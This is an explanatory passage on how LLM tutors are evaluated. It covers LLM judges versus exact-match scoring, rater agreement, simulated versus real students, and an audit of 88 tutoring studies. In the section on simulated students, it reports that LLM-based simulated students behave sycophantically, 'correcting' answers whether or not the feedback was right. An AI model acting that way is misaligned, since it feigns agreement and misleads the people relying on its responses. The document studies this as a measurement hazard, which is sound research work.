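Developers use LLMs as judges because thousands of conversations are too many to read by hand, and the results depend heavily on the instructions they give the LLMs. Lee and colleagues had a simulated student try a new problem after each of 2,250 tutoring conversations, then scored each conversation in three ways. Tutoring succeeded 42.1% of the time under a rule that looked for the exact expected answer, 45.8% under a rule that extracted numbers and allowed small differences, and 81.3% under an LLM judge that also accepted paraphrases and evidence of sound reasoning.

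LLM judges from three developers came within a few points of one another and agreed well with people on a sample of 200 cases, so the 39-point gap comes from the definition of success rather than from an unusually generous judge. An exact-match rule can reject a correct answer in unexpected wording, and the lenient rule can credit a student who reasons well but never reaches the answer. The better rule depends on whether the student needs to pass an exam or understand an idea, so a published success rate means little without the rule used to calculate it.

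In the PresenceBench study, two human raters agreed closely on whether a reply was correct (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and on whether it suited the user's supposed state (0.88), but much less on which of two replies was better (0.55). This is a reason to ask raters whether a reply contains a particular change rather than which reply they prefer.

### Simulated students and real ones

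Simulated users let researchers run thousands of conversations without harming anyone if an experiment goes badly. Lee and colleagues could hardly have given real struggling students the wrong diagnosis on purpose. But a simulated user is usually an LLM that can already answer correctly. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that simulated students corrected their answers at similarly high rates whether the feedback addressed their misconception, addressed a different one, or only told them they were wrong.

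This offers another explanation for the result with wrong diagnoses. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or they may have used it and the simulated students recovered as easily with the wrong help as with the right help. The score would stay flat either way. A developer can test the simulator first by giving it feedback that should not work and checking that the simulated students stay confused.

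*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* lists further hazards, including a simulator that behaves as if it had read the answer and one that shares the judge's biases because both are the same model. The MisconceptDialogue study did use GPT-5-mini as both simulator and judge, but it also used judges from other developers, which reduced the concern about shared biases.

Simulated students also cooperate. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 9,000 tutoring chats from nine datasets. An LLM judge rated how far each student took up the tutor's guidance, for instance by answering its question or trying the step it suggested. A score of 1 means the student followed the tutor throughout, and −1 means the student set the direction.

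| Type of chat | Datasets | Average uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring benchmarks, mostly with simulated students | 4 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Real students using chatbots designed to guide them | 3 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Real students using chatbots without such a design | 2 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

The highest figure in the middle row, 0.68, comes from a collection chosen to show effective use. The other two datasets average 0.36 and 0.30. In the bottom row, the chatbots offered little guidance for students to take up, which lowers the score regardless of the students. Two human raters agreed with 79% of the judge's uptake scores, so small differences are not reliable, but the gap between the benchmarks and ordinary use is large.

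Among real students, more guidance from the chatbot was associated with only slightly more uptake. Neagu and colleagues suggest that ignoring a chatbot has no social consequences, whereas ignoring a human tutor's question would seem rude. They also argue that ignoring the chatbot is not always a mistake. A student who has worked on a problem for hours may need the answer, and one who changes the subject may know exactly what they don't understand.

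A tutor can do well on a benchmark by asking good questions and still fail with students who do not answer them. Paired-state tests should start from real logs and include impatience among their states. If the edited message is "I've been at this for two hours, just tell me", a sensitive tutor should change its reply as much as it would for "I'm confused", but in a different way.

### How few studies join the stages

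*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* includes an audit of 88 studies of LLM tutoring published up to August 2026. The audit recorded which parts of the process each study contained.

| Part of the process | Studies out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Estimates the student's state explicitly | 20 |
| Uses that estimate to choose what the tutor does | 14 |
| Has an explicit teaching policy, such as rules for when to give hints | 62 |
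| Evaluates the quality of the teaching | 77 |
| Reports what happened to the student or the task afterwards | 34 |
| Has the state estimate, its use, the policy and an outcome together | 9 |

Most studies judged whether the teaching looked good, and few traced it from a student's state to a result. Some did not set out to do this because they only built a dataset or tested a judge. Ten of the 88 studies measured learning in real students, and one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

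The count of nine is generous because it includes the experiment by Borchers and Shou, in which no child received the suggested messages. By the audit's coding, only one of the nine, a five-month high school trial by Chung and colleagues, measured learning in real students. Students whose practice adapted to their interactions with the system did better on an unaided final exam than students who followed a fixed sequence. However, the system adapted only the order and difficulty of the practice problems. None of the 88 studies measured what students learned from explanations that a tutor had adapted to their inferred state.
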